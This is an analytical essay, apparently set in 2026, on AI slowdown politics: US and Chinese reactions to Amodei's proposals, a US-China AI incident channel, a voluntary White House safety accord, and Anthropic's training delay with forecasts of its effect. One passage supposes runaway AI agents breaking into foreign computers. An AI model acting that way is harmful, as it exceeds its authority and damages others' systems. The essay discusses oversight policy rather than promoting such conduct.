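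### Refusal in Washington and objections in Beijing

Trump answered the next day that there could be guardrails, but he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). On 14 September he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call to a conference. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, who told companies they could slow down without "anyone else's permission". Sacks suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would handicap smaller rivals.

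Sacks is right that Anthropic could slow itself down, but based on Gan's model, doing so alone would probably hurt the company badly and achieve much less than a rule that applied to all AI companies.

China objected to the order of steps in Amodei's plan for an AI slowdown. Amodei had asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*). The newspaper argued that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese AI first, widen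 the gap and only then negotiate a slowdown, according to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (ABC Color, 2026).

That summary is unfriendly but has some basis, since Amodei does want to keep the export controls while seeking China's co-operation on safety. The United States and the Soviet Union had also disagreed over the order of steps in the Baruch Plan, and China might see little reason to accept a pause that kept it in second place. Amodei can answer that the controls give the United States enough of a lead to slow down safely, and something to trade in negotiations.

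### The hotline and the White House accord

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks later. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points and gives November as the date of the next meeting. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said it must always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

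A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, runaway AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese computers and Beijing thought the US government was attacking, though it would not limit what anyone builds. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and several others attended without signing. Each company promised four layers of control:

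- Internal safeguards to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including safeguards against unintended hacking.
- An internal team to check that the safeguards work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members to receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The one-page accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it "a start". Gan expects the accord not to slow the race because it contains no limit on speed.

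Still, the accord brought xAI and Meta into a common set of promises, and Trump signed it only two weeks after dismissing the warnings as a hoax. Public pressure and the companies' calls for oversight had probably moved him towards some checks, though the companies had not persuaded him to slow the race.

### The delayed training run

In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report to protect commercial secrets, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

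On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

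He also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, as part of a law that would also mandate risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians from wide ranges, and the two waiting periods apply the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

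| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

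The pretraining delay comes out so small because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its other research continues, and that run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects the continuing research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all. On Lifland's figures, it would make up for more than 90% of the 42 days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every new model and prevents each one from being used in the research that would produce the next.

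The estimate concerns when dangerous AI arrives, and timing was only part of the purpose. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to security and safeguards, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and says it fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If a better-protected model is harder to steal or less likely to misbehave, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if the race as a whole barely slows. Nobody outside the company has enough information to say how much safer the model will be.

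### Self-interest and self-regulation

Critics have an obvious commercial explanation for all this. Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November for about $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company's October filing for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among its business risks. Meanwhile, its new products had come out on schedule. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

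The earlier disclosure makes the announcement look like publicity, but it also makes the delay more believable, because lying to investors in a prospectus is illegal. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. By his account, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions was also expensive. This doesn't prove that its motives are pure, but a policy can benefit both a company and the public.

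Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them inside banks, whereas an AI company can send its evaluators home. Karpf also expects evaluators who work beside much better-paid engineers to eventually want to join them. He compares the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

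METR's experience supports some of this criticism. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but the company decides what they can see and publish. Still, METR told the public that Anthropic was speeding up, which a completely captured evaluator might not have done.

Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough. He wants a law that lets the government block dangerous models, leaves states free to go further and keeps companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. Such a law would answer the complaint about self-regulation better than the accord does, but it depends on Congress, which has not yet passed one.

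### Too little restraint or too much

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day rule almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, which would make the waits total 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

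Others object to the strategy itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of the proposed law but argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can run its "race to the top", and is drawing others into both races. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also propose a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

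Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and the benefits are large. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason for this belief and no way for Anthropic to discover that it was wrong. Early in the year, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised Amodei for proposing to begin with transparency laws when he expected powerful AI within one or two years. By November he had gone further and wanted mandatory testing and speed limits.

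The fear of losing to China is an argument against slowing down. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the six-week delay set American AI back by the full six weeks, it would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. If it set American AI back by only two or three days, as Lifland estimates, it would use up less than 2%. So, judged by timing alone, the delay can't both help China seriously and improve safety greatly. A slowdown long enough to satisfy Lifland or Häggström would be much riskier, unless China slowed down too.
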